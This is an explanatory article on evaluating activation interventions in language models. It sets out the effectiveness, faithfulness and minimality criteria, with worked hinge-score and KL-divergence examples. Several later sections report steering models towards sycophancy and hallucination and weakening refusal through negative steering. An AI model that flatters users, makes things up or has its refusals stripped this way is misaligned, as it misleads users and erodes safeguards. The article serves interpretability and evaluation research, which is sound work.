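# Judging activation interventions on language models by effectiveness, faithfulness and minimality

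## What an activation intervention is and why three criteria are used to judge it

An activation intervention changes the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a text. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the values set by training, and the change lasts only while the researcher applies it. For example, a researcher can alter some of these internal numbers so that the model continues the prompt "Rome is in" with "France" instead of "Italy", or so that a model that mistakenly answers "France" answers "Italy". Researchers use such interventions to control what models write and to find out which parts of a model produce a given behaviour.

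Flipping a model's answer is weak evidence that an intervention is good, because an edit that garbles everything the model writes may flip the answer too. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) proposed judging interventions by their effectiveness, faithfulness and minimality.

### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If it splits "Rome is in" into three tokens, one per word, it then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of being the fourth. Most current models do this with an architecture called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it step by step.

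The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries in the smallest version and 1,600 in the largest. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 48 in the largest. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block gathers information from the current token position and the positions before it, and so moves information along the text. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

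h_mid = h_in + attention output

h_out = h_mid + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, while every block takes its input from it and adds its result back. In the example, the vector at the position of "in" starts with no information about Rome. The model computes its prediction from the vector at the last position, so at least one attention block has to carry information about Rome to that position before "Italy" can get the highest score.

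After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a large matrix, the unembedding, which yields one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p(Italy) = exp(logit of Italy) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one, and it determines the ratio of their probabilities. If "Italy" had a logit of 14 and "France" one of 12, "Italy" would be e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "France". The logits of other tokens don't affect this ratio, but they do affect the combined probability of the two answers.

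An activation vector, or activation for short, is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer, one token position and one site. The site can be the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream after both outputs have been added to it. An intervention point is a combination of layer, position and site where a researcher changes the activation. A ten-token prompt in the 12-layer GPT-2 has 240 intervention points for the attention and MLP outputs alone. Changing an activation also changes everything the model computes from it, in later layers and, through attention, at later token positions.

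### Three ways to change an activation

The best-known intervention adds a vector to the activation. With h for the original activation, v for the added steering vector and β for the intervention strength, the edited activation is

h + βv

Setting β to zero removes the intervention, and changing the sign of β pushes the model the opposite way. Adding a steering vector (0.5, 3) with strength 1 to a toy activation (2, −1) gives (2.5, 2), which changes both the length and the direction of the activation.

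Researchers obtain v in different ways. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent, which adjusts the vector in many small steps to raise the probability of a chosen target sentence. Added in the middle layers of the smallest GPT-2, the resulting vectors made the model reproduce the target sentences almost perfectly. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained the vector without optimisation. They ran the model on a pair of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations for a new prompt. Stoehr and colleagues also used gradient descent, learning a separate steering vector for every intervention point.

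An intervention's effect depends heavily on its strength. When Subramani and colleagues pushed the sentence "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment, strengths of 0.5 and 1 left it unchanged. At 1.5 the model produced "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and at 2 it produced the fluent "the taste is unpleasant." The same strength β can also be a small change in one layer or model and overwhelm the activation in another, because activation vectors are much longer in some than in others. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of the added vector βv divided by the average length of the unedited activations at that layer.

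Stoehr and colleagues' own proposal is to multiply the activation by a number. Each intervention point gets one learned activation scalar α, and the edited activation is

h(1 + βα)

With α = 0.5, the toy activation (2, −1) becomes (3, −1.5) at β = 1 and (1, −0.5) at β = −1. At β = 1, a scalar of −1 deletes the activation, and anything lower reverses it. The formula amounts to adding βαh, so the scalar is a restricted kind of steering vector that always lies along the activation itself. It can strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model has computed at a point, but it cannot add anything new there. It is also easy to interpret, unlike a learned steering vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. A large positive α marks a place where amplifying the model's own computation favours the correct answer, at least in combination with the other edits.

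The effect of a scalar also depends on the site. At the attention or MLP output, it changes how much that block contributes to the residual stream. Scaling the residual stream itself has a less obvious effect, because transformers of this kind normalise the vector to a standard scale before each block uses it. According to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the smallest GPT-2 normalises it once more just before the unembedding, so multiplying the whole residual stream by 1.5 after the last layer would leave the logits practically unchanged. At an earlier layer, the same factor does have an effect, because it increases the weight of everything already in the stream relative to what later blocks add.

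Steering vectors and activation scalars, as Stoehr and colleagues learn them, belong to fixed token positions. A scalar learned for the fourth token applies to the fourth token of any new prompt, even if the country's name now stands in sixth place. The new prompt has to match the old one in length and, ideally, in syntax. To get round this, they introduced dynamic scalars, which they compute from the activation itself:

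α = g · (h / ‖h‖)

Here g is a learned vector, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction of h, so α is large and positive when the activation points the same way as g, near zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Each layer and site has one g, used at every token position, so the intervention works on prompts of any length. In effect, g detects activations that matter to the task, and the intervention strengthens or weakens them. The drawback is that g has as many entries as the activation, while a fixed scalar is a single number.

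### The two test tasks

"Rome is in" is only an illustration. Stoehr and colleagues ran their experiments on two tasks in which the model has to choose between two single-token answers.

The country-capital conflict task comes from Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. A typical prompt is "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". The prompt supports "Paris", while what the model learned in training supports "Berlin". Stoehr and colleagues count "Berlin" as correct and "Paris" as wrong. This is a convention, and someone who wanted a model to follow its prompt would swap the labels. The model's answer is probably easier to change on some prompts than on others. In one model they studied closely, Du and colleagues found evidence that a statement in the prompt sways the answer less when it concerns something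 that occurs often in the training data.

In the indirect object identification task, the prompt is a sentence such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to", and the model should continue with "Anne" and not "Tom". Wang and colleagues devised the task because it has a simple solution, which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 sentences, the smallest GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the correct name than to the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, so much of the probability can go to words other than the two names.

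Both tasks suit a first test of an intervention method because they have clear right and wrong answers and researchers can generate the prompts from templates. Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are small and synthetic.

### Steering a model and learning how it works

People intervene on activations for two purposes, and an intervention can serve one of them well and the other badly.

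One purpose of an activation intervention is to control a model's behavior. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) treats steering as a way of adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. For this purpose, the model should behave as intended without becoming worse at other things. It hardly matters where in the model the edit takes place, and methods of this kind often change activations or weights throughout the model.

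The other purpose is explanation, and Ostermann and colleagues note that activation interventions began as experimental tools for it. In activation patching, a common technique, researchers replace an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from a different prompt's run and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this across the model to give each location a score. The aim is to find the locations responsible for a behaviour, so an edit that changes every location at once helps little, even if it works well.

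Stoehr and colleagues want one method to do both jobs. They assume that a component is influential for a task only if changing it meaningfully alters the model's behaviour on that task. If no change to the MLP output in layer 20 moved the model from "Italy" towards "France", there would be little reason to believe that layer 20 supplies the answer. They concede that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, since interventions at other locations may work just as well.

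Switching off a component can change a model's output less than the component's normal role would suggest, because other components can take over. Wang and colleagues found parts of the smallest GPT-2 that copy the correct name to the output only after researchers disable the parts that normally do so. The claim of necessity is therefore safer as a statement about all possible changes to a component, including amplifying and reversing it, than as a statement about removal alone.

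### The three criteria

The criteria follow fairly directly from wanting both control and explanation. Effectiveness is how reliably an intervention changes the targeted answer or behaviour in the intended direction. Stoehr and colleagues want a positive β to favour the correct answer and a negative β to favour the wrong one. Faithfulness is how closely the edited model's behaviour matches the original model's, apart from the intended change. Minimality is how few parameters, locations or units the intervention changes.

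Someone who only wants to control a model could use only effectiveness and faithfulness. Minimality matters mainly for explanation, because a researcher can examine a handful of edited locations but not a thousand. Faithfulness matters for both control and explanation, because it protects the user from side effects and guards against mistaking general damage to the model for a specific effect on the task.

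Stoehr and colleagues took faithfulness and minimality from research on circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that researchers propose are responsible for a behaviour. In that research, Wang and colleagues had used the two criteria alongside completeness and had defined faithfulness differently. Stoehr and colleagues also trained their interventions on a weighted sum of effectiveness, faithfulness and minimality, as well as judging them by these criteria.

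Their largest models were GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Pythia-1.4B, with 1.4 billion. They expected computing power to be the only obstacle to using larger ones. Later studies have steered much larger models. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusal, and argues that a change in the target behaviour does not by itself make an intervention usable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares 23 methods at two model sizes and scores both intended effects and side effects. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) raised the rate of one pattern of response in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 0% to 86% by adding a single direction to its activations, while a random direction of the same length changed nothing. The study compared six models from different companies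 but steered only Llama in this way. The technique requires access to a model's weights, which ruled out four of the six, and of the remaining two, only Llama had published weights that matched the version evaluated in the study.

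## Effectiveness: whether the intervention changes the answer as intended

Stoehr and colleagues measure effectiveness by running the edited model twice on each prompt, once with β = 1 and once with β = −1. The correct answer should have the higher logit in the first run, and the wrong answer should have it in the second. Their score is based on the size of any shortfall in logits, so it depends on how often an intervention fails and by how much.

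### The hinge score

For a set of prompts, the score is

E_m = −average of [max(0, w⁺ − c⁺ + m) + max(0, c⁻ − w⁻ + m)]

Here c⁺ and w⁺ are the logits of the correct and the wrong answer at β = 1, and c⁻ and w⁻ are the same logits at β = −1. The margin m is the lead the favoured answer must have. Since max(0, x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, each term is zero once the favoured answer leads by at least m. Until then, it equals the amount by which the lead falls short of m. Machine-learning researchers call this function a hinge because its graph is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line. Because of the minus sign, the best possible score is zero.

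Take the prompt "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:", with invented logits. Suppose the unedited model gives "Berlin" 12 and "Paris" 13, and so repeats the false statement. The edited model gives:

| Run | Logit of "Berlin" | Logit of "Paris" | Shortfall at m = 0 | Shortfall at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 14 | 12.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| β = −1 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 0 | 1.6 |

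The intended token wins both runs, so E_0 is 0. With a margin of 2, neither lead is large enough, and E_2 is −2.1.

The second run matters because a model that already answers correctly would pass the first without any edit. If the intervention does nothing, both runs are identical, and the prompt's contribution to E_0 is minus the absolute logit difference, which is −1 in the example. On Wang and colleagues' sentences about Anne and Tom, where the average logit difference was 3.56, an intervention that does nothing would score −3.56 or slightly worse. If an edit raises the logit difference by s at β = 1 and lowers it by s at β = −1, the shortfall disappears only when s is at least as large as the model's initial preference. Real models don't respond this symmetrically, but the edit always has to overcome that preference.

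Stoehr and colleagues use the margin for training and set it to zero for evaluation. Without a margin, gradient descent stops improving the result on a prompt once the favoured answer is ahead by any amount, and such a small lead may not carry over to a new prompt. They tried margins of 0, 1, 10 and 100. A lead of 10 logits already makes one answer about 22,000 times as probable as the other, so the larger margins in effect train the intervention to favour an answer as strongly as the faithfulness and minimality terms allow. Larger margins also produced scalars further from zero.

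### Limits of the hinge score

Two interventions can have the same E_0 but very different flip rates, where the flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes as intended. An intervention that works perfectly on nine prompts out of ten and misses by 10 logits on the last has an E_0 of −1.0 and a flip rate of 90%. An intervention that misses by 1 logit on all ten prompts also has an E_0 of −1.0, but its flip rate is 0%. Only an E_0 of exactly zero determines the flip rate, which is then 100% (ties aside).

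An edit that wipes out the model's preference can still score near zero. If the edit leaves the logits for "Berlin" and "Paris" within 0.01 of each other in both runs, E_0 is no worse than −0.02, even though the intervention does not steer the model toward either answer. Scoring with a margin of 1 would expose this, because the shortfall would be about 2 per prompt. Publishing the flip rate next to E_0 would also help.

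The score also depends on only two logits. In the example, the word "The" could have a logit of 17 at β = 1, which would make it about 20 times as probable as "Berlin". E_0 would still be 0, even though the model would most likely begin its answer with "The". The score also does not distinguish between raising the correct answer and lowering the wrong one. An edit that moves "Berlin" from 12 to 10 and "Paris" from 13 to 8 counts as a success at β = 1, but it makes both answers less likely if the other logits are unchanged. Stoehr and colleagues rely on their faithfulness term, a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, to penalise such changes.

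### New prompts and a new template

An intervention that works only on the prompts used to train it is of little use. Stoehr and colleagues trained interventions for the smallest GPT-2 on the country-capital task and computed E_0 on three sets of prompts:

| Intervention | Training prompts | Test prompts | Different template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation scalars | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
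| Dynamic scalars | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

The fixed scalars fell about a logit short even on the training prompts. Steering vectors and dynamic scalars did much better on those prompts, and their results were only slightly worse on the test prompts. All three did worse on the different template, which uses different wording to ask about the same kind of conflict. The gap between −2.10 and −2.16 is too small to favour either method.

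Stoehr and colleagues describe the steering vectors as generalizing strongly to a new template. They find this surprising because each vector is tied to a fixed token position, and the new template moves the important words. All prompts had the same length, as fixed interventions require. They suspect that much of the effect comes from the last position, which stays last in any template. In a separate case study on Pythia-1.4B, intervening at the last position alone appeared to be highly effective.

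"Strong" is a generous description of a result that falls more than two logits short on average. The result may still be a large improvement on the unedited model, but we can't tell because the table includes neither that model's score nor a flip rate. The table also covers only one choice of training settings. In a wider search over settings, the steering vectors lost much more of their effectiveness on test prompts, probably because they have so many parameters that they overfit.

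### Steering with patching scores

Methods for finding important parts of a model usually give each location a score, and Stoehr and colleagues asked whether such scores could also steer the model. They used the scores from three methods directly as the scalars α in the formula h(1 + βα), choosing β but doing no further training.

The first method was activation patching, scored by the change in the logit difference. The second was attribution patching, which estimates that change from gradients and so avoids a separate run for every location. The third, direct logit attribution, measures how closely an activation aligns with the answer tokens' unembedding vectors. This captures the activation's direct contribution to the logits but not its effects through later layers.

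Interventions based on scores from activation patching and attribution patching flipped the smallest GPT-2 model's answer on a country-capital prompt and on a test prompt about another country. Interventions based on direct logit attribution failed on both. All the methods had highlighted some of the same important tokens, such as the false capital "London", so overlap in the highlighted tokens does not guarantee that an intervention will work.

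The comparison is only a demonstration on a couple of prompts. It is also complicated by scale, since direct logit attribution gave much larger scores than the other methods. A set of scalars could have the right signs and proportions and still fail at β = ±1 because every value is ten times too large. Stoehr and colleagues propose holding the patching scores fixed and learning the best β for them, which would help distinguish scores with the wrong pattern from scores that are only wrongly scaled.

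### Flip rates and random directions

Later studies often report flip rates, which are easier to interpret, and compare them with the effect of pushing the model in a random direction. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied whether models settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each model and task, they averaged the activations just before the reasoning began, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction. On questions the model had answered correctly, they pushed the model towards the opposite answer while it wrote and counted how many answers flipped.

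A control experiment used random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the steering direction. Steering along the learned direction always flipped more answers, but the random vectors also flipped many, with the flip rate generally levelling off at around 50%. Guessing between two equally common answers would produce the same rate, so a 50% flip rate on a yes/no task may mean only that the edit has broken the model. Random vectors had less effect on the two largest models, so the learned direction stood out more clearly in them.

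Strong edits also produced more answers that Cox and colleagues' program could not read. They computed flip rates from the readable answers only and omitted any strength with fewer than 20 readable answers. This is reasonable, but a flip rate can stay high while the model produces fewer and fewer usable answers. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which reasons at length before answering, steering flipped a negligible number of answers, even on a task where the direction predicted the final answer well.

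One random direction makes a poor control. In *GEMS* (2026), random vectors from three seeds raised the probability of a target group of words on 10% to 76% of prompts, depending on the condition, with a mean of about 48%. The learned vectors averaged 77%. A researcher who tested only one random vector could therefore conclude that the learned one was barely better or nearly eight times as good, depending on the draw. Similarly, in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of the targeted outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. The learned direction still had a clearly larger effect, moving the outcome by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one.

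Raj ran more thorough controls at 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended option by 0.124 on average, counting only the two options offered. Three kinds of control vector had almost no average effect: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with the "positive" and "negative" labels shuffled, and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. The gain therefore probably did not come from the vectors' length or from general disruption. These controls do not show that the model itself uses the steering direction to produce the behaviour, and testing that would also require controls at random locations.

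### Answer letters and answer meanings

Even an intervention that beats random directions may be steering something other than the intended answer. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a steering direction from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then kept the direction fixed and reassigned the letters. If the direction represents the idea of "expected", steering should favour whichever letter now stands for it.

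The effect of steering mostly followed the answer letter rather than its meaning. With the original letters, steering shifted the log-probability margin towards the target by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of random directions. With the letters reassigned, it shifted the margin towards the old letter by 3.00 to 4.13. The shift towards the intended meaning was at most 2.18, and in the worst case steering moved the model away from the intended answer, with a shift of −0.97. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the effect did follow the meaning. Cox and colleagues guarded against steering towards a letter by randomising which letter stood for "yes" and which for "no". The problem doesn't arise in this form in Stoehr and colleagues' tasks, where the answers are words.

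### Demanding the exact answer

A stricter test is possible when a theory predicts exactly what the model should write after the edit. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used addition, where changing the digit carried from one column to the next should produce a specific new answer. In 1234 + 2314 = 3548, for example, nothing carries from the units into the tens. If an intervention made the model proceed as though a 1 had been carried, the model should write 3558. Any other new answer would be a failure, even one with the right tens digit and a wrong digit elsewhere.

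Dalton tested two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an early one that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and the final one. The main intervention swapped a learned part of the activation between two addition problems with opposite carries. On 64 new pairs of problems, it produced the complete predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the early version and eight pairs (12.5%) in the final one.

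In the early version, the swap changed the target digit in just 1.6% of cases but changed at least one other digit in 37.5%. Counting any change in the answer as a success would have made this intervention look far more effective than it was.

Two other interventions did no better. Replacing the activations of eight tokens with those from a problem with the opposite carry made the model rank the predicted digit above the original one in 42.2% of cases, but never produced the full predicted answer. Dalton also trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations. The probes detected the carry with moderate accuracy, but shifting activations along a probe's direction had no more effect than shifting them by the same amount in random directions.

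The model may still use an internal carry despite these failures. The information may be spread over more tokens or layers than the interventions reached, and Dalton leaves this open. The exact-answer test also mixes effectiveness with faithfulness, since the model must change one digit and preserve the rest. This is an advantage when testing a claim about how a model computes something, because a hinge score on the tens digit alone could look good while the whole sum was wrong.

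### Open-ended text

Most uses of a language model involve free text, which has no single correct token. Two papers from 2024 tried to measure effectiveness in this setting too.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, proposed two measures. The intervention success rate is how often strengthening a feature makes the corresponding content appear in the output. The coherence-intervention tradeoff is how grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt the text remains as that success rate rises. They tested ten easily detectable topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, on 210 open prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". They counted an intervention as successful if the topic word appeared in the text. A Llama model rated coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model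 that wrote the text.

The second measure is necessary because the first is easy to satisfy. One heavily edited model gave its favourite song as "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" by Yoga Yoga Yoga, which counts as a success on the first measure when the intended topic is yoga.

The logit lens and the tuned lens did best overall among the methods tested. The logit lens uses the unembedding to turn an intermediate activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To steer with it, Bhalla and colleagues raised the score of the topic word and converted the scores back into an activation. The tuned lens adds a learned correction. At close to normal coherence, the two reached success rates of around 0.5 and 0.6. Steering vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into many separate features) generally needed larger edits and did more damage for the same success rate. The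 probes did not give good control even though they had identified the topics with 100% accuracy.

The test probably favours the lenses somewhat, because they act directly on the scores of vocabulary tokens and an intervention succeeded if a particular word or phrase appeared. But none of the methods did as well as asking the model to talk about the topic. Prompting also generally worked better on harder targets, such as making the model reply in French.

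Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, were more concerned with how researchers had been testing interventions. They set out four requirements:

- The test should use open-ended text, or whatever setting resembles the intended use.
- It should take account of the probabilities that the model assigns, as well as the text it happens to produce.
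- Its results should be comparable across behaviours.
- It should compare the edited model with a useful baseline, normally the unedited model.

Two examples show why the first two matter. Both use contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference between activations for many pairs of opposing answers and adds the result to the model's activations. Pres and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 7B Chat more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept changes to itself. The edited model said yes when asked, in multiple-choice form, whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. When asked without the answer options, it said it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

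The second example concerns short-sightedness. The model, steered to prefer immediate rewards, still wrote that it would rather wait a year for a better car, but the steering had made the intended answer more likely. At the word that decided the answer, "latter" (wait) and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another random sample could easily have gone the other way. In the unedited model, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely tokens.

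Pres and colleagues then scored interventions by how they changed the probabilities of ready-made continuations that matched or opposed the desired behaviour. They looked most closely at cases where the unedited model's preference was weakest. An intervention on selected attention heads for truthfulness raised the log-likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.08 on their normalised scale and lowered that of untruthful ones by the same amount. Contrastive activation addition for short-sightedness lowered both kinds, the matching ones by 0.02 and the opposing ones by 0.05. Because the opposing ones fell further, this would count as a small success on a measure based only on the difference between the two, and also on the hinge score. Steering for sycophancy had almost no effect on whether the model preferred truthful continuations.

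They concluded that earlier reports may have overstated how well such interventions work and that the results depend on the behaviour. The evidence is fairly thin because it comes from one model and 50 prompts per dataset, and GPT-4 wrote the continuations, which Llama might never produce itself.

### What later work found

Later studies support the warning about multiple-choice tests, but these tests can understate an intervention's effect as well as overstate it. Gao and colleagues applied published steering vectors to two Llama 2 models and compared multiple-choice results with ratings of free text. Steering towards hallucination (making things up) worked in both formats. Steering towards refusal produced a large gain in multiple choice but no detectable increase in free text. Steering towards sycophancy had a slightly negative result in multiple choice but clearly increased sycophancy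 in free text, so a researcher relying on multiple choice would have discarded an intervention that worked.

In Raj's results for four models, average sycophancy in free text, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering, which is the intended order. Negative steering reduced refusal, but positive steering did not increase it. Hallucination rose slightly with steering in either direction. Gao and colleagues and Raj both found that steering towards sycophancy worked and that steering towards refusal failed to increase refusal in free text. Their results for hallucination differ, perhaps because they used different models and steering strengths.

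Raj also fixed each intervention's settings before testing it on new questions, where the average gain was 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings. The effect weakened when Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language research and tested them on the other subject. Where the original gain had been reliable, the typical vector kept a little under half of it. Stoehr and colleagues' table shows a similar pattern, with new prompts of the same kind reducing effectiveness much less than a new template did.

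Scoring success together with text quality has since become normal practice. According to *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), researchers now mostly use a language model to judge both in open-ended text. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) counts an output as a success only if it shows the target behaviour and remains readable. The yoga song would fail under this rule. However, the study reports the best result over a range of layers and strengths, so its success rates may be higher than a user would get with settings fixed in advance.

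Bhalla and colleagues note that AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, gave results similar to their finding about prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* also supports that finding. At both model sizes it tested, no activation steering method was more effective than prompting without also causing greater side effects.

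## Faithfulness on the edited prompt: how far the output probabilities move

To detect damage that the hinge score misses, Stoehr and colleagues compare the edited and original models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. They describe a faithful intervention as one that affects only the answer tokens, but their formula also counts the change in the answer tokens, which is the change the researcher wanted.

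### KL divergence and the faithfulness score

The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) · ln(P(token) / Q(token))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. If an edit changes a model's probabilities for two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the edited distribution from the original is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. This is the average log-ratio of the edited model's probability to the original's, taken over the tokens that the edited model writes. Since e^0.37 is about 1.4, the geometric mean of that ratio is about 1.4.

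The faithfulness score adds up the divergences for the two runs that the effectiveness score also uses:

F = −average over prompts of [KL(edited at β = 1 ‖ original) + KL(edited at β = −1 ‖ original)]

The best possible score is 0. An intervention that does nothing achieves it, so F is informative only alongside a measure of effectiveness. F also penalizes departures from the original model even where that model is wrong. If the unedited model repeats the false statement that Paris is the capital of Germany, an edit that corrects it lowers F. Since F adds the two runs together, a penalty of 0.2 nats in each gives the same score as no penalty at β = 1 and 0.4 nats at β = −1. Reporting the runs separately would avoid this. Stoehr and colleagues compute F only on the task's own prompts, so it does not measure harm to unrelated tasks.

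### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. F uses the divergence of the edited distribution from the original, and the opposite direction can give very different results. In both edits below, the other tokens keep their proportions to one another.

| Edit | KL(edited ‖ original) | KL(original ‖ edited) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a token that had a probability of 0.15 | 0.16 | infinite |
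| Raise a token from 0.0001 to 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The direction in F heavily penalises an edited model for writing things the original would almost never have written, which suits a test for garbled text. It penalises the model only lightly when a reasonable continuation disappears, which may also matter to a user who wants varied output.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same asymmetry by blending the predictions for two prompts. Minimising the divergence in the direction that F uses gave a blend that favoured tokens suited to both prompts, such as "the" and "called", and suppressed "Paris" and "Berlin", which each suited only one. Minimising it in the opposite direction gave a weighted average of the two distributions, so both cities kept some probability.

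### Splitting the score into three parts

A rule known as the chain rule separates the wanted change from the rest. Let a be the combined probability of the two answer tokens in the original model, and a′ their combined probability in the edited one. Then

KL(edited ‖ original) = KL between groups + a′ · KL within the answers + (1 − a′) · KL within the rest

The between-groups part compares (a′, 1 − a′) with (a, 1 − a), which measures how much probability has moved between the answers and all other tokens. The part within the answers compares the models' probabilities for the two answers, after rescaling each model's pair to sum to one. The part within the rest does the same for the remaining tokens.

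The identity is well known. *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022) used a version with a single target class instead of the two answers to analyse how a small model learns to imitate a larger one. *Rethinking Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2025) derives the version for two groups. In *FishBack* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues apply a closely related split to steering. Stoehr and colleagues do not split their score. The example below is not theirs, and its numbers are invented.

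A hypothetical model has a vocabulary of four tokens. After the question about Germany's capital, it assigns probabilities of 0.60 to "Berlin", 0.20 to "Paris", 0.15 to "The" and 0.05 to "Yes". At β = −1 the intervention should make "Paris" more probable than "Berlin". The table compares three edits that do so.

| Edit | "Berlin" | "Paris" | "The" | "Yes" | Between groups | Within answers | Within rest | Total KL |
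|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean swap | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.439 | 0 | 0.439 |
| Edit that promotes "Yes" | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.417 |
| Swap with leakage | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.028 | 0.385 | 0 | 0.413 |

(The columns for the three parts include their weights, so they add up to the total.)

The clean swap fits the verbal definition exactly, since it exchanges the probabilities of the two answers and leaves the other tokens alone, yet it scores 0.44 nats. The edit that promotes "Yes" scores lower, at 0.42 nats, and so counts as more faithful, although it makes an unrelated token almost six times as probable. This difference shows up in the part within the rest, which measures shifts among the other tokens. That part is zero for the clean swap and 0.245 nats for the "Yes" edit, the largest of that edit's three parts.

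Some of this edit's advantage comes from a weaker flip. It puts "Paris" only 0.06 logits ahead of "Berlin", whereas the clean swap makes "Paris" three times as probable as "Berlin". A weaker flip moves the output probabilities less, though any flip must move them somewhat if the model starts with a preference. With a margin of zero, the hinge score does not distinguish the two flips.

This also complicates a result from Stoehr and colleagues, who found that high effectiveness on the training prompts went with low faithfulness on the test prompts and took this as a sign of overfitting. They may well be right, but the flip itself lowers F, so an intervention that strongly flips answers on new prompts would score lower even if it left every other token's probability unchanged.

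### Leakage when the flip is equally strong

The third edit in the table makes "Paris" three times as probable as "Berlin", just as the clean swap does. It also moves ten percentage points of probability from the answers to "The" and "Yes", yet its total measured change is smaller than the clean swap's. This is because the change in the odds between the answers is weighted by a′, the probability the edited model gives to the answers. Lowering a′ reduces the measured change by 0.055, while moving probability between the groups adds only 0.028. Training an intervention to maximise F therefore favours moving some probability to unrelated tokens.

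Park and colleagues give essentially this explanation for leakage they observed. They show that, under certain assumptions, adding a fixed vector to a model's last activation amounts to minimising the divergence in the direction that F uses. In Gemma-3-4B, Google's open-weights model, they tried to change verbs such as "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates" after a prompt ending in "to build and". Partway through the change, plain vector addition moved a good deal of probability to "to". An alternative method, which minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, moved probability almost directly from one verb form to the other. The leak was small when nearly all the probability already lay on the pairs of words they wanted to exchange, and in those cases plain addition sometimes worked well.

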